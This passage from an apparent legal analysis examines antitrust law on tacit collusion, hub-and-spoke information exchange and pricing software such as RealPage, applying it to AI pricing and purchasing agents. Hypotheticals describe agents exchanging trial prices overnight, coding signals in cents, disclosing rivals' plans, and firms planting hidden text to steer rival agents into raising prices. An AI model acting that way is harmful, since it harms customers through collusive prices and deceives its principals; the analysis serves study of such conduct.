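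US law permits parallel pricing unless there is other evidence of an agreement. In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), several film distributors refused to let a suburban cinema show new releases first. Each had its own reason to refuse, since downtown cinemas were more profitable, and the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Court said it was "not in itself unlawful" for firms in a concentrated market to recognise their shared interests and keep prices high. In *Twombly* (2007), it held that a complaint must allege facts that suggest an agreement, because parallel conduct alone is just as consistent with independent decisions.

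Sethi's *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* describes a case about petrol stations on the island of Martha's Vineyard, where prices averaged 56 cents a gallon more than on nearby Cape Cod. An appeals court found no evidence of an agreement, because each station could easily see and follow the others' prices. The stations asked whether they were supposed to stop posting prices, and the court agreed that such a requirement would make no sense.

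In *Foley* (1979), estate agents from the Washington area met for a private dinner. The host announced that he would raise his commission from 6% to 7% whatever the others did, and several of them later raised theirs. The courts treated this as a conspiracy, even though nobody had made an explicit promise. Customers learned nothing from the announcement, since only competitors were in the room.

Roughly, a firm that raises a price customers can pay and waits to see who follows has only sent a signal. The signal becomes an accepted invitation if the firms communicate about a common plan and then act on it. Courts look for "plus factors", meaning evidence beyond the parallel prices, such as private contacts or actions that would not make sense for a firm acting alone.

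In the 1960s the antitrust scholars Donald Turner and Richard Posner debated whether the law should go further. Both accepted that firms can agree through actions as well as words. Posner compared a price leader to someone who offers a reward for a lost dog, since anyone who returns the dog has accepted the offer. He thought Section 1 was broad enough to cover tacit collusion and that penalties could deter it.

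Turner's practical objection was that a seller with few rivals has to consider how they will respond, and a court cannot sensibly order it not to. If one of three sellers doubles its output, each rival can lose half its sales and will respond, whereas among a hundred sellers each rival would barely notice. A court that ordered lower prices instead would become a price regulator. Courts have largely followed Turner. Posner, by then a judge, wrote a 2015 opinion rejecting a claim against mobile phone companies over the price of text messages, because follow-the-leader pricing is lawful.

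### Shipping lines and concrete makers

European law also protects ordinary price announcements. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court of Justice held that producers did not collude merely by announcing their prices to customers each quarter, since each made its announcement without being sure what the others would do.

The European Commission was more concerned about announcements that gave customers little information. Container shipping lines used to announce general rate increases, usually three to five weeks in advance. They gave the size of the increase, the route and the date, but not the full new price. Other lines would announce similar increases, and some lines would then postpone or change theirs. The Commission suspected that the announcements let the lines test each other's intentions.

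In July 2016 the European Commission accepted legally binding commitments from fourteen container shipping lines without finding that they had broken the law. For three years from December 2016, the lines would stop announcing price increases without stating the resulting price. Any future price they announced had to include the main charges in the total, such as those for fuel and terminal handling. They could not announce it more than 31 days before it took effect, and they could charge less than the announced price but not more.

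These commitments made the announcements more useful to customers. However, the maximum did little to make a failed proposal expensive, because a line that announced a high price could still charge the old one if nobody followed, and would lose only the customers who had already booked elsewhere. The American ban on first ticket dates dealt with this problem more directly, but customers lost reliable advance notice.

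Prices can also rise after publication when nobody is signalling. The Danish concrete prices described earlier rose by 15 to 20% within a year after the competition authority began publishing them in 1993, even though builders could read the figures as easily as concrete makers could.

Until then, suppliers had offered customers confidential discounts, so none could be sure what its rivals charged. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that a stronger economy and a shortage of capacity explained little of the increase. Their preferred explanation, less intense competition, fits the earlier calculation that a secret discount is less attractive if rivals will soon see it. The study does not prove that anyone coordinated, and a supplier that read the official figures and stopped offering discounts would have done nothing illegal.

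### Announcements that only software reads

ATP's fares were public in a limited sense. Travel agents could look up only one route at a time, and their screens did not show the footnote codes. The airlines had the full data and used programs to find which proposals were linked. The government's case therefore rested partly on the airlines' ability to use information that passengers could not.

The OECD similarly distinguishes genuinely public information from information that is public only in name, for example because it is expensive to collect or hard to piece together. It adds that public information seemed safe partly because firms could not use much of it to monitor rivals in real time, and that automation has weakened this assumption. An AI agent that reads every page a rival publishes can use much of that information.

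Suppose wholesaler A's agent adds "$22 from 1 January" to the product data behind A's website. Bakers who visit the site see only today's price of $20. Wholesaler B's agent reads the line and adds the same one to the data behind B's site. If B's agent had put $21, A's agent could have changed its figure or moved the date, as the airlines did. No bakery has yet bought a sack at the new price, and neither wholesaler has lost a sale.

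An American plaintiff could argue that the agents had negotiated an agreement, although the airline settlement is not binding precedent. The plaintiff would still have to show that the two firms were responsible for their agents' actions. A European authority could argue that the price was confidential in practice, because customers did not know it, and it was certainly a future price.

The result might be different if bakeries also used agents. A bakery's purchasing agent might read the line and order extra flour in December. The announcement would then be useful to a customer even though no human saw it. A court could draw on the shipping commitments and ask whether the price was complete, whether it bound A, and whether it appeared when buyers were placing orders. The website's logs could show whether any buyer's software ever requested the data.

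The airline decree let carriers say publicly that rising costs would probably lead to higher fares, as long as they gave no dates or amounts for particular routes. The government thought such statements were too general to help airlines coordinate. But a language model that reads "we expect to recover our wheat costs this winter" can look up wheat prices and estimate the increase per sack. Its estimate may be poor, and two agents may reach different estimates. Even so, rivals can now learn more from general statements than they could in 1994.

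The case is easier if people set up the channel. If competitors knowingly planted the kind of hidden text that Prompers and colleagues describe, to make each other's agents raise prices, this would be an ordinary price-fixing agreement carried out in an unusual way.

### Prices that work as messages

The government allowed weekend fare rises because they put sales at risk for at least a day. Software can make that risk very small. In the earlier model of the two flour wholesalers, each earns $400 a week when both charge $20. If one raises its price to $22 and the other does not follow, its profit falls to $300 a week. The unmatched rise costs it about $14 if it lasts a day, about one cent if it lasts a minute, and nothing if it happens when no bakery is ordering, such as at three in the morning.

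Two agents could therefore exchange hundreds of proposals overnight, all at prices that were technically available. The government's reasoning about airlines suggests a way to distinguish these proposals from real prices. The government protected fares that "reasonable, informed consumers" were likely to consider while they were on sale, and the decree banned any fare meant only to communicate. A price that lasts thirty seconds in the middle of the night would probably fail that test. Outside such a decree, the test is only guidance, and a plaintiff would still need to prove an agreement.

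An agent can also send a message in the last digits of a price. Customers would hardly notice a price of $20.17 instead of $20.00, but the 17 cents could refer to a product or a date. American's fares between Dallas and Atlanta worked similarly, because their amounts matched its Chicago fares. Such a code would be strong evidence if investigators could show that both agents understood it. Without that, an unusual number of cents proves very little, because pricing software routinely produces such prices.

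The hardest case is one where each agent charges real prices, watches its rival and learns that price cuts are unprofitable, without using coded signals or brief trial prices. AI sellers have reached high prices in experiments where they saw only each other's prices. Under current US law, this looks like the conduct of the Martha's Vineyard petrol stations, except that it happens faster.

### Sethi's argument that existing law is enough

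Sethi thinks courts could already condemn this. In Sethi's view, tacit collusion is a form of joint conduct that is lawful only because courts have trouble proving it and cannot forbid it without also discouraging useful behaviour. Sethi argues that algorithms remove both difficulties, because an expert can examine how software sets prices and a court can order a firm to change the software without setting prices itself. Using an algorithm that rewards rivals for high prices and punishes them for low ones would then be a plus factor, evidence from which a court could infer a tacit agreement.

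For an algorithm with fixed rules, an expert would read the code and look for prices that depend on a rival's. Sethi regards a rule that sets the price at 0.998 times a rival's as a clear example. But competitive prices can also depend on rivals' prices, so an expert who looked only for this link would wrongly implicate firms that are not coordinating. In the flour model, each wholesaler's most profitable price is 10 + *r*/2, where *r* is its rival's price, even though the two are not coordinating.

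For an algorithm that learns, Sethi suggests running a copy in a simulated market, making the rival cut its price and watching the response. This can be more informative. Suppose the rival cuts its price from $20 to $18 for a week:

| Reply | Sacks sold | Profit that week |
|---|---|---|
| $19 | 75 | $225 |
| $18 | 100 | $200 |
| $17 | 125 | $125 |

An agent that replies with $19 earns as much as it can that week. One that drops to $17 gives up $100, which makes sense if it expects the lower price to deter its rival from cutting prices again. An agent that matches at $18 gives up only $25, so its motive is less clear.

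The expert also needs to know the agent's costs. If flour cost this wholesaler $14 a sack but the expert thought it cost $16, the expert would mistake the most profitable reply, $18, for a sacrifice. A copy of a language model would also need the same instructions and saved notes as the original.

A second difficulty is finding an agreement. The FTC alleges that Amazon used an algorithm called Project Nessie to predict whether other online shops would follow a price increase. According to the FTC, Amazon raised prices where it expected them to follow and reversed the increases if they did not, earning more than $1 billion from the practice. In 2024 a court let the claim proceed under the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition, but treated the practice as Amazon's own conduct. Under Section 1, a plaintiff would have to identify a rival that had agreed to it, and the shops that followed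 may not have known that Nessie existed.

Sethi would answer that the law should look at how a strategy works, and that a strategy that depends on rivals' cooperation is collective in substance. This argument is strongest when several firms use software built to reward and punish each other, and much weaker when only one firm has such software and its rivals simply follow prices they can see.

### Harrington's ban and the case for leaving it alone

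In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning certain pricing algorithms. He thought that courts would not find an agreement when software learned to collude without communication between firms. Under his rule, a firm would break the law by using an algorithm with a prohibited property, even without an agreement. Experts could check for the property by reading the algorithm's code or by feeding it data and observing the prices it sets.

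To decide what to prohibit, researchers would let algorithms learn in simulated markets, where some would learn to collude and others to compete. They would look for properties that appeared only in the colluding algorithms, then test whether banning those properties lowered prices without making the algorithms worse at responding to demand. Harrington expected the harmful properties to be largely separate from the useful ones.

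This rule avoids stretching the word "agreement", and firms could test their software before using it, or an authority could certify it. But the rule depends on a list of properties that researchers have yet to establish for real markets. It also suits software with a stable strategy better than a language model, which may behave differently when someone rewrites its instructions. For example, a firm could pass the test and then add an instruction that makes the agent punish price cuts.

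Others would apply the same law to software as to people. In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the FTC, suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". On that test, a program may watch rivals' prices and follow them if Bob may. A related argument compares pricing algorithms to binoculars. If two petrol station owners bought binoculars to read each other's signs, no court would ban the binoculars. Sethi replies that binoculars only help someone see prices, whereas an algorithm also contains the strategy for responding to them, and a court can examine and change that strategy.

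This reply works well against a fixed rule. Amazon allegedly switched its Nessie program on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, so a court could presumably order it to leave such a program off. The remedies are less convincing for agents that learn. Sethi suggests withholding rivals' past prices, because an agent without that history cannot punish earlier price cuts. But an agent can match a cut within seconds using only the current price, and that alone can make cutting prices pointless. Sethi also suggests that developers penalise collusion during training. That requires a reliable measure of collusion, and most firms that rent a language model do not control its training.

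A court could still forbid a firm from telling its agent to raise prices and hold them if rivals follow, and could check the agent's written instructions for this. It could also ban overnight test prices without affecting what customers pay. But if the agent's only instruction is to maximise profit, the court would have to order it to ignore how rivals will react, and Turner's objection applies to that order as much as to one given to human managers.

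## The British toy and football shirt cases and quotes passed on by a trading partner

A firm tells its suppliers and customers many things that it would never tell a competitor. A flour wholesaler that plans to raise its price may warn the mill, because it expects to need less flour. Suppose the mill's selling agent then struggles to get a second wholesaler to accept a higher price for flour, and reassures it that the first wholesaler is about to charge more too. The second wholesaler has now learned the first's plans in an ordinary negotiation, although the two have had no contact.

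Most dealings between firms' AI agents are between buyers and suppliers. British cases about football shirts, toys and cheese set out when information passed between two competitors through a trading partner makes them parties to a concerted practice.

### England shirts at £39.99

In early 2000 the usual British price for an adult England football shirt was £39.99. Sports Soccer, a discount chain, charged £32 to £34. Its larger rival JJB Sports had fought a price war with it until April and did not want another during that summer's European Championship. According to the Court of Appeal's *Argos Ltd and Littlewoods Ltd v OFT* (2006), JJB's managers repeatedly complained to Umbro, which made the shirts, about the discounts and told it to "get it sorted". Umbro had reason to listen, since JJB spent £10.3 million that year on Umbro's replica kit and another £20.5 million on its own-brand goods.

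The information then travelled in three steps:

1. JJB told Umbro that it would charge £39.99 unless others discounted.
2. Umbro assured Sports Soccer that the other big retailers would not undercut £39.99, and hinted that it might otherwise receive fewer shirts. Sports Soccer agreed to raise its price.
3. Umbro told JJB that Sports Soccer had agreed.

Sports Soccer raised its price on 3 June and kept it there until England went out of the tournament.

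JJB argued that it had only told a supplier its own price, and that Umbro could have answered its complaints lawfully, for instance by charging JJB less for the shirts. The Court replied that JJB had been demanding an end to Sports Soccer's discounts, so it must have realised why Umbro was asking about its price. JJB also pointed out that its price never changed, but the Court answered that deciding not to discount is conduct on the market as much as discounting is.

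### Toys in two catalogues

Argos and Littlewoods sold toys through printed catalogues that came out twice a year. Each set its prices about two months before publication and could barely change them until the next season. By the time either saw the other's prices, it was too late to respond, so each had reason to keep its prices low.

Hasbro, which made Action Man and Monopoly, wanted Argos and Littlewoods to charge its recommended prices. Its account managers asked each retailer what it intended to do, shared the answers with each other, and then told each retailer what they had learned. In May 2000 one of them emailed Littlewoods a list of products and "prices that Argos have committed to". The account managers were vaguer with Argos, telling its buyer only which prices they expected from other retailers. The authority found no direct contact between Argos and Littlewoods. Neither retailer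 gave a guarantee or faced a penalty for backing out.

Argos's buyer expressed disappointment that Hasbro had shared Argos's plans. The Court accepted the lower tribunal's answer that a buyer who kept hearing about other retailers' plans from Hasbro must have realised that those retailers were hearing about Argos's. The tribunal had set the fines at £15 million for Argos and £4.5 million for Littlewoods. Hasbro paid no fine because it had come forward with the evidence.

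### The A to B to C test

The Court dismissed the retailers' appeals on liability and set out a test. Retailer A, supplier B and retailer C are all parties to a concerted practice that restricts competition by object if:

- A tells B its future prices, and may be taken to intend that B will influence the market by passing them to other retailers;
- B passes them to C, which may be taken to know the circumstances in which A disclosed them; and
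- C uses the information in deciding its own prices.

The case is stronger still if C's plans travel back to A, as they did with both the shirts and the toys.

The lower tribunal had gone further and thought A should be liable if it was reasonably foreseeable that B would use the information to influence the market. The Court doubted that this was enough if A had not actually foreseen it, but did not need to decide, because all the retailers had known what was going on. It also remarked that the case did not concern unconscious disclosure, such as by someone talking in their sleep. If an AI agent reveals a price plan for no reason, that may be closer to unconscious disclosure than to what JJB did.

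Under the judgment, a retailer and its supplier may still discuss likely retail prices, margins and wholesale terms as part of ordinary business, as long as they keep the discussion between themselves. A retailer may also complain about a rival's prices to get better terms for itself.

### How Tesco escaped most of the cheese case

In 2002 British farmers blockaded creameries over the low price of milk. Cheese makers proposed to raise their wholesale prices by £200 a tonne, or 20p a kilo, and to pass the money on to farmers. A supermarket that accepted had to charge shoppers more or earn less. If it raised prices and its rivals did not, it risked losing customers. The cheese makers could reduce that risk by telling each chain what the others planned.

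In 2011 the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), a predecessor of the CMA, fined four supermarket chains and five dairy processors £49.51 million over dairy prices, according to Mondaq's *CAT partially allows Tesco appeal against OFT decision on dairy retail prices*. Only Tesco, which faced a fine of £10.4 million, appealed over cheese. In *Tesco Stores Limited v Office of Fair Trading* (2012), the Competition Appeal Tribunal examined each alleged exchange separately, upheld three of the findings for 2002 and set aside five. It also found too little evidence of collusion by Tesco in 2003, according to Retail Gazette's *OFT ruling on Tesco price-fixing overturned* (2012).

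In one of the exchanges that the Tribunal upheld, Sainsbury's told the cheese maker McLelland when it would raise its retail prices, and McLelland emailed some of this information to Tesco's buyer. McLelland needed to know certain retail prices because it printed them on packs of varying weight. But Sainsbury's had also given it the dates of price rises for brands that other companies supplied. McLelland had no use for those dates in its dealings with Sainsbury's, and this helped persuade the Tribunal that Sainsbury's meant the information to reach other supermarkets.

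In a similar exchange, Asda's planned prices reached Tesco through a different cheese maker, Dairy Crest. The Tribunal saw no obvious legitimate reason for Asda to have revealed them, but the OFT could not show who at Asda had told Dairy Crest, or in what terms. It therefore could not prove that Asda had intended or foreseen that Dairy Crest would pass the prices on, so Tesco was not liable for receiving them.

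When a retailer gives its plans directly to a rival, the disclosure is nearly always enough to show intent. The Tribunal refused to presume intent when the information passed through a supplier, because the retailer would then be liable for whatever its supplier chose to do. Knowing that the supplier *might* pass the information on was not enough, and accidental disclosures were unlikely to count. The OFT suggested that suspicion or risk-taking should be enough, but the Tribunal did not decide that point because the OFT had not relied on it in its original decision.

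The recipient's state of mind matters too. If Tesco's buyer had believed that a cheese maker was only guessing about the market, Tesco would not have had the required knowledge. But a recipient that knows where the information came from can't avoid liability just because it suspects the information is false.

### Toys "R" Us and the promises it relayed

In the leading American case, the intermediary was a buyer that passed on suppliers' promises about whom they would sell to. Toys "R" Us made about 20% of US toy sales, according to Quimbee's *Toys “R” Us, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, and faced competition from cheaper warehouse clubs such as Costco. The FTC's *Opinion of the Commission* (1998) found that the retailer had induced many manufacturers to agree, with it and with each other, to sell to the clubs only on worse terms or not at all.

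The clubs' toy sales were growing fast, and manufacturers did not want to give up that business while their rivals kept it. Each went along because Toys "R" Us assured it that the others would too. If a manufacturer complained that a competitor was still supplying the clubs, Toys "R" Us threatened to stop buying the competitor's toys. Mattel's sales to the clubs fell from over $23 million in 1991 to $7.5 million in 1993, according to the FTC.

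A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2000. According to LexPlug's *Toys "R" US, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, the court found that the separate agreements amounted to a horizontal conspiracy because the retailer coordinated them and each supplier's participation depended on the others'. That interdependence was the rim that American courts look for in hub-and-spoke cases. Toys "R" Us would have been within its rights to announce, on its own, that it would not buy from manufacturers that supplied the clubs.

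FTC commissioner Orson Swindle was not convinced that the manufacturers had agreed with each other, because nearly all the evidence came from the retailer's own executives (Swindle 1998). Transcripts from a purchasing agent would have the same weakness. They might show that the agent told every supplier the others had agreed, but the agent could have been bluffing.

### Two uses of a quote

The reasoning in these cases helps explain why it is normally lawful for a buyer to quote one supplier's offer to another, although none of the cases concerned that practice.

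Suppose a bakery chain's purchasing agent needs 1,000 boxes of paper bags. One supplier, North, quotes $100 a box, and its competitor South quotes $96. The agent tells North that it has an offer of $96, and North lowers its price to $94. The bakery saves $2,000 compared with South's offer.

In this example the suppliers are the competitors and the bakery is the intermediary. Parts of the test seem to fit, because the agent passed South's price to North, which knew that it came from a rival's bid and used it to set its own. But South disclosed its $96 price to compete for an order, and would presumably prefer North not to know it. Even if South expected the agent to show the price to other suppliers, as experienced sellers often do, it had no reason to want a lower price from its competitor as a result.

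Now suppose the agent asks both suppliers what they plan to charge all their customers next quarter, and tells each what the other said. North plans to charge $104 and South $98. After learning North's price, South raises its own to $102. If South sells 10,000 boxes a quarter and keeps all its customers, it earns an extra $40,000, some of it from the bakery.

The agent did not need to know either supplier's prices for other customers in order to buy its bags, just as McLelland did not need to know dates for other companies' cheese. If the suppliers answered because they expected the agent to pass their plans on, the test is probably met. The first time, they might claim they had no idea the agent would do this. By the next quarter, each has received the other's plans from the agent, so a supplier that answered again would be in the same position as Argos's buyer. An American plaintiff would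 also have to show an understanding between the suppliers, which would be easier if each had told the agent that it would raise its price only if the other did.

The direction of the price change is useful evidence of purpose. The Tribunal drew a similar distinction in *Tesco*. A retailer that plans a price cut may tell its supplier in order to ask for a lower wholesale price to help pay for the cut. The retailer has fewer good reasons to tell the supplier about a price rise.

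Quoting a low offer can still backfire. If North and South had secretly agreed to charge $100, North would learn from the agent's message that South was cheating. In the earlier model of collusion, that cuts the time to detection, perhaps from months to a day. North also learns from an exact figure how far it has to come down. It might have offered $92 if the agent had said only that it had a better quote. North can't be sure that the $96 is real, and it must not ring South to check, the way the plasterboard makers in *Gypsum* rang each other.

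### When the agent passes on the figure unprompted

Suppose nobody at the bakery told the agent to ask about next quarter's prices or share them. The agent had both figures in its notes and mentioned them while chatting about the market. A human buyer would rarely do this, because the bakery ends up paying more. A buyer might do it if the bakery had a secret discount and wanted rival bakeries to pay $102, much as Toys "R" Us wanted to put the clubs at a disadvantage. Without a motive like that, the disclosure looks like an accident.

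But the test depends on the suppliers' states of mind, so the lack of an instruction from the bakery doesn't settle the matter. If North's sales manager mentioned the $104 with no idea that the agent would pass it on, the test is not met, even if prices rise. If the manager knew that the agent repeats everything and named the figure so that South would hear it, A's intention is established, even though nobody at the bakery knew about it.

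Past dealings could show which is more likely. If the agent had revealed rivals' plans in two of its last 50 negotiations with North, the manager knew only that the $104 might reach South, which was not enough in *Tesco*. If it had done so in 48 of them, the manager could hardly deny expecting the $104 to reach South. The cases set no percentage at which a risk counts as foresight.

Intent is harder to prove if North's plans came from its own selling agent. The Tribunal accepted that courts cannot see into another person's mind and must infer intent from what the person knew, said and did. An agent's logs may record all of this, including what it had learned about the bakery's agent and whether the $104 had anything to do with the order. An expert could also rerun the negotiation, telling the selling agent in 100 runs that the buyer shares what it hears and in another 100 that the buyer keeps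 it confidential. If the agent revealed North's plans 80 times in the first set and 10 times in the second, it was probably disclosing them because South would hear. If the two counts were similar, it would probably have disclosed them whether or not South would hear. No court has yet decided whether the first pattern would count as intent, or whether that intent would be attributed to North.

The bakery's own position is unclear. The test does not mention B's state of mind, perhaps because Umbro and Hasbro knew what they were doing. Read literally, it would make the bakery a party to the concerted practice whenever the two suppliers met the conditions that apply to them. The bakery would reply that a concerted practice requires firms to cooperate knowingly. A court would then have to decide, as after *Eturas*, whether the agent's knowledge counts as the bakery's.

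The CMA now advises businesses to be more careful than these judgments clearly require. It warns that a firm may be breaking the law if it can "reasonably expect" that a pricing recommendation draws on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has said so. This advice is about firms that receive information, but it resembles the foreseeability standard that the Court of Appeal doubted. If courts also applied that standard to firms that disclose information, North could be liable for telling an agent its plans when it had good reason to expect the agent to repeat them, even if it never considered the possibility.

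## RealPage and shared pricing software fed with rivals' data

RealPage, a software company in Richardson, Texas, collected private lease data from competing landlords, ran the data through its pricing software, and sent each landlord recommended rents. A landlord could therefore act on its rivals' information without seeing any of it. RealPage usually worked less directly than the suppliers in the toy and cheese cases, who told one retailer what another was planning. Each landlord had a contract with RealPage, but it was less clear whether the landlords had agreed to anything with each other.

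### How private leases became recommended rents

RealPage sold three pricing products. According to the Justice Department, two of them, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, took data automatically from the programs landlords use to collect rent and track leases. The data included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The third product relied on figures landlords typed in, which sometimes included private information about rivals.

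RealPage used the pooled data to train models that predicted, for example, how likely a tenant was to renew. At runtime, the software used these models and private data from a building's competitors to calculate a rent for that building. Fortune (2025) reports that landlords received recommendations daily and did not have to follow them.

The government alleged that several of the software's features favoured higher rents. The software used competitors' rents to set a price range for each type of apartment. It could recommend more than the top of the range but not less than the bottom. If the range was $1,800 to $2,200, it could recommend $2,300 for a popular building but not $1,700 for a half-empty one. Another feature raised the recommended rent once a type of apartment reached its target occupancy.

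Renters alleged in a private lawsuit that RealPage's staff also encouraged landlords to accept the recommendations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2023). They said RealPage's "pricing advisors" reviewed landlords' decisions every day, questioned refusals and aimed for an acceptance rate of 80 to 85%. They also said that RealPage told some executives at quarterly meetings how much revenue it thought their refusals had cost them, and that from late 2019 it tracked which employee had asked to depart from a recommendation.

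RealPage had a reason to care whether competing landlords all raised their rents. If nine landlords raise their rents and a tenth doesn't, the tenth can fill its building with the others' tenants. By the end of 2022, according to the complaint, landlords were using the software to price more than four million apartments.

### A letter to eight film distributors

The Tennessee court illustrated the rim requirement with five fish markets that each agree with the same fisherman to sell trout at 5% above the market price. These agreements are vertical because each is between a supplier and a customer. They have a rim only if the markets also share an understanding that they will all charge the higher price.

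Competitors rarely write such an understanding down, so courts have to infer it. The classic case is *Interstate Circuit* (1939). In 1934 the manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors and named all eight as recipients in every letter. He wanted them to stop cheaper cinemas from later showing the same major films for less than 25 cents or in a double bill. The distributors largely complied, and there was no direct evidence that they had discussed his request with each other.

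The Supreme Court inferred an agreement anyway, because each distributor knew that the others had received the same demands. Each risked losing business to the others if it imposed the restrictions alone, but all of them could profit if they acted together.

The Apple e-books case shows how a contract can depend on what competitors do. In 2010, as Apple prepared to sell e-books on the iPad, Amazon was selling many new titles for $9.99, which publishers thought was too low. Apple offered the publishers contracts that let them set prices, up to caps of often $12.99 or $14.99, while Apple kept 30% of each sale. If another shop sold a book for less, the publisher had to match that price in Apple's shop.

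On a $12.99 e-book, the publisher received about $9.09, often less than Amazon had been paying it. If Amazon kept charging $9.99, the publisher would have to match that price in Apple's store and would receive only about $7. The contract made sense if the publishers could force Amazon to accept higher prices too, and they had a much better chance of doing that together. Apple kept them informed about how many others had signed, and five of the six largest publishers signed.

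In 2015 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the finding that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among the publishers. The court applied the per se rule. The dissenting judge would have used the rule of reason because Apple was not a publisher and was entering a market that Amazon dominated.

Sharing a supplier is not enough to prove a rim, the agreement among competitors in a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Plaintiffs also need to show parallel conduct and plus factors. In the Sixth Circuit, which includes Tennessee, the strongest plus factor is usually conduct that would have been against a firm's own interest if it had acted alone.

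### The Tennessee ruling

In December 2023 Chief Judge Waverly Crenshaw decided whether two groups of renters could proceed with their lawsuits. The landlords argued that the renters had described, at most, a hub-and-spoke conspiracy with no rim, meaning no agreement among the landlords themselves, because each landlord had its own contract with RealPage and they had started using the software at different times. The lawyers for tenants of ordinary apartments rejected the hub-and-spoke label and said the landlords had fixed prices among themselves, while RealPage had only helped.

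Crenshaw found that the contracts were direct evidence of vertical agreements. The renters' lawyers also relied on a landlord's executive who had said that the software "helps us to work together" with competitors. Crenshaw considered the remark significant but not direct evidence of price fixing, because it took several inferences to get from it to an illegal agreement.

According to Bisnow's *Judge Rejects RealPage’s Motion To Dismiss Rent-Fixing Lawsuit*, the judge's "most persuasive evidence" was the undisputed fact that each landlord gave RealPage its private data knowing that RealPage would require the same from the landlord's competitors and use all of it to recommend rents. A landlord acting alone would have little reason to help its rivals set their prices. Midpage's *In re Realpage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (2023) lists *Interstate Circuit* among the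 authorities for the ruling, along with a later case in which companies joined a conspiracy one by one. The landlords' different starting dates therefore did not defeat the claim.

The judge applied the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, so the renters had to show market power or actual harm. The ordinary tenants had alleged enough to continue, but a separate group of student renters had not. The students alleged that some landlords accepted 98 to 99% of RealPage's recommendations. But they did not plausibly show that the landlords had power over rents in particular regions, partly because nearly all the statements they relied on concerned revenue rather than prices (Mondaq, 2024).

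In December 2024 a federal judge in Seattle took a stricter view in a similar case against Yardi, another software company, and held that the per se rule applied to the alleged conspiracy. The Tennessee case ended without a trial. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlements in October.

### The government's settlement with RealPage

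The federal government sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. It argued that each landlord had agreed with RealPage to share private data and to use software designed to align rents, and that these agreements together harmed renters. Its case relied less on an agreement among the landlords themselves.

RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. A judge had approved it by 19 May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage did not admit breaking the law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) reads partly like a software specification:

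| Part of the system | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Generating rents | No private data from other owners, with narrow exceptions |
| Training models | Other owners' private data must be at least 12 months old and not come from active leases |
| Location data in training | Nothing more specific than a state for the three current models, or the whole country for new ones |
| Limits on price changes | Equal limits on increases and decreases, set by the landlord |
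| Recommendations | No obstacles to rejecting them and no rewards for accepting them |
| Oversight | A monitor for three years, with a possible 18-month extension |
| Duration | Seven years, though the government can end it after four |

The 12-month limit reflects the usual length of an American lease. Suppose RealPage trains a model on 1 July 2026. It can use a one-year lease that started on 1 June 2025, because the lease has ended and is more than 12 months old. It can't use an 18-month lease that started on the same day, because the tenant is still paying that rent. But once a copy of the database is 16 months old, no lease in it counts as active under the decree. The Justice Department explains that only about 7% of leases last longer than a year.

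RealPage can use other owners' rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. Even in that model, it can't use them to calculate a market rent. The department reasoned that the state-level limit on location would stop the software from learning about a particular local market, because states tend to be larger than cities' rental markets. That reasoning is weaker for Rhode Island, which lies entirely inside the Providence metropolitan area.

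When a new building doesn't have enough history for the software to work, RealPage must first look for data from the same owner's other buildings. If there is none, it can use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area until the new building has two years of its own. It can't use the same data for two competing buildings in one area.

RealPage also can't give those two buildings the same "synthetic curve", an estimate of supply or demand that it creates without private or transaction data. The department was concerned that competitors using the same curve could end up with similar rents. In this respect, the decree covers shared pricing methods as well as shared data.

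The decree also bars RealPage from calculating the top or bottom of the price range from other owners' private data. If the range is $1,800 to $2,200 and the software can go 10% above the top, to $2,420, it must also be able to go 10% below the bottom, to $1,620. The software can't artificially reduce the number of apartments it aims to let, which could push up rents.

A group that favours tougher enforcement criticised the settlement, and the government replied that the settlement fully resolved the problem (Perlman (2026), *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). Several states are still pursuing their own claims. RealPage argues that the federal settlement made those claims moot, which the states dispute (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Washington, D.C., has a separate lawsuit, but a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date (Law360,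 *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

### Greystar, Willow Bridge and direct talks between landlords

If software no longer shows landlords how full their competitors' buildings are, they might call each other to find out. The settlements with property managers cover both the software and direct contact between competitors.

Greystar manages more than 820,000 rental units, according to Courthouse News. A judge approved its settlement on 2 March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026) bars Greystar from disclosing private data to other landlords, asking them for it or using it when setting rents. The ban covers calls, text messages, chats, shared documents and online forums, as well as exchanges through an intermediary. Greystar also can't agree with another landlord, even tacitly, to use a particular pricing product.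 Such an agreement could form the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

Greystar manages buildings for many different owners, so it could become a hub itself. Two investors might own apartment blocks across the street from each other and hire Greystar to run both. The judgment prohibits Greystar from using software that pools the two owners' private data.

Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 units, agreed to similar terms in July 2026. It has its own pricing software, RaMi, so the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) also restricts the data RaMi can use. RaMi can't use private data from outside landlords in training or at runtime. It also can't pool rents, discounts or occupancy rates from different owners whose buildings Willow Bridge manages. These restrictions prevent Willow Bridge from replacing RealPage's data with pooled data from its own clients.

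The rule on direct talks has limited exceptions. For example, Willow Bridge can share data with someone who wants to buy a building, as long as nobody uses the data to set rents. In September, the government announced a settlement with a third manager, Pinnacle. The Justice Department says Pinnacle's pricing staff must confirm under penalty of perjury that they have not asked competitors for private data to use in setting rents.

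These decrees would probably cover a message from one landlord's AI agent to another's, since they apply to private data passed on in any form. They don't require proof that the message led to an agreement on rents.

### Whether the software raised rents

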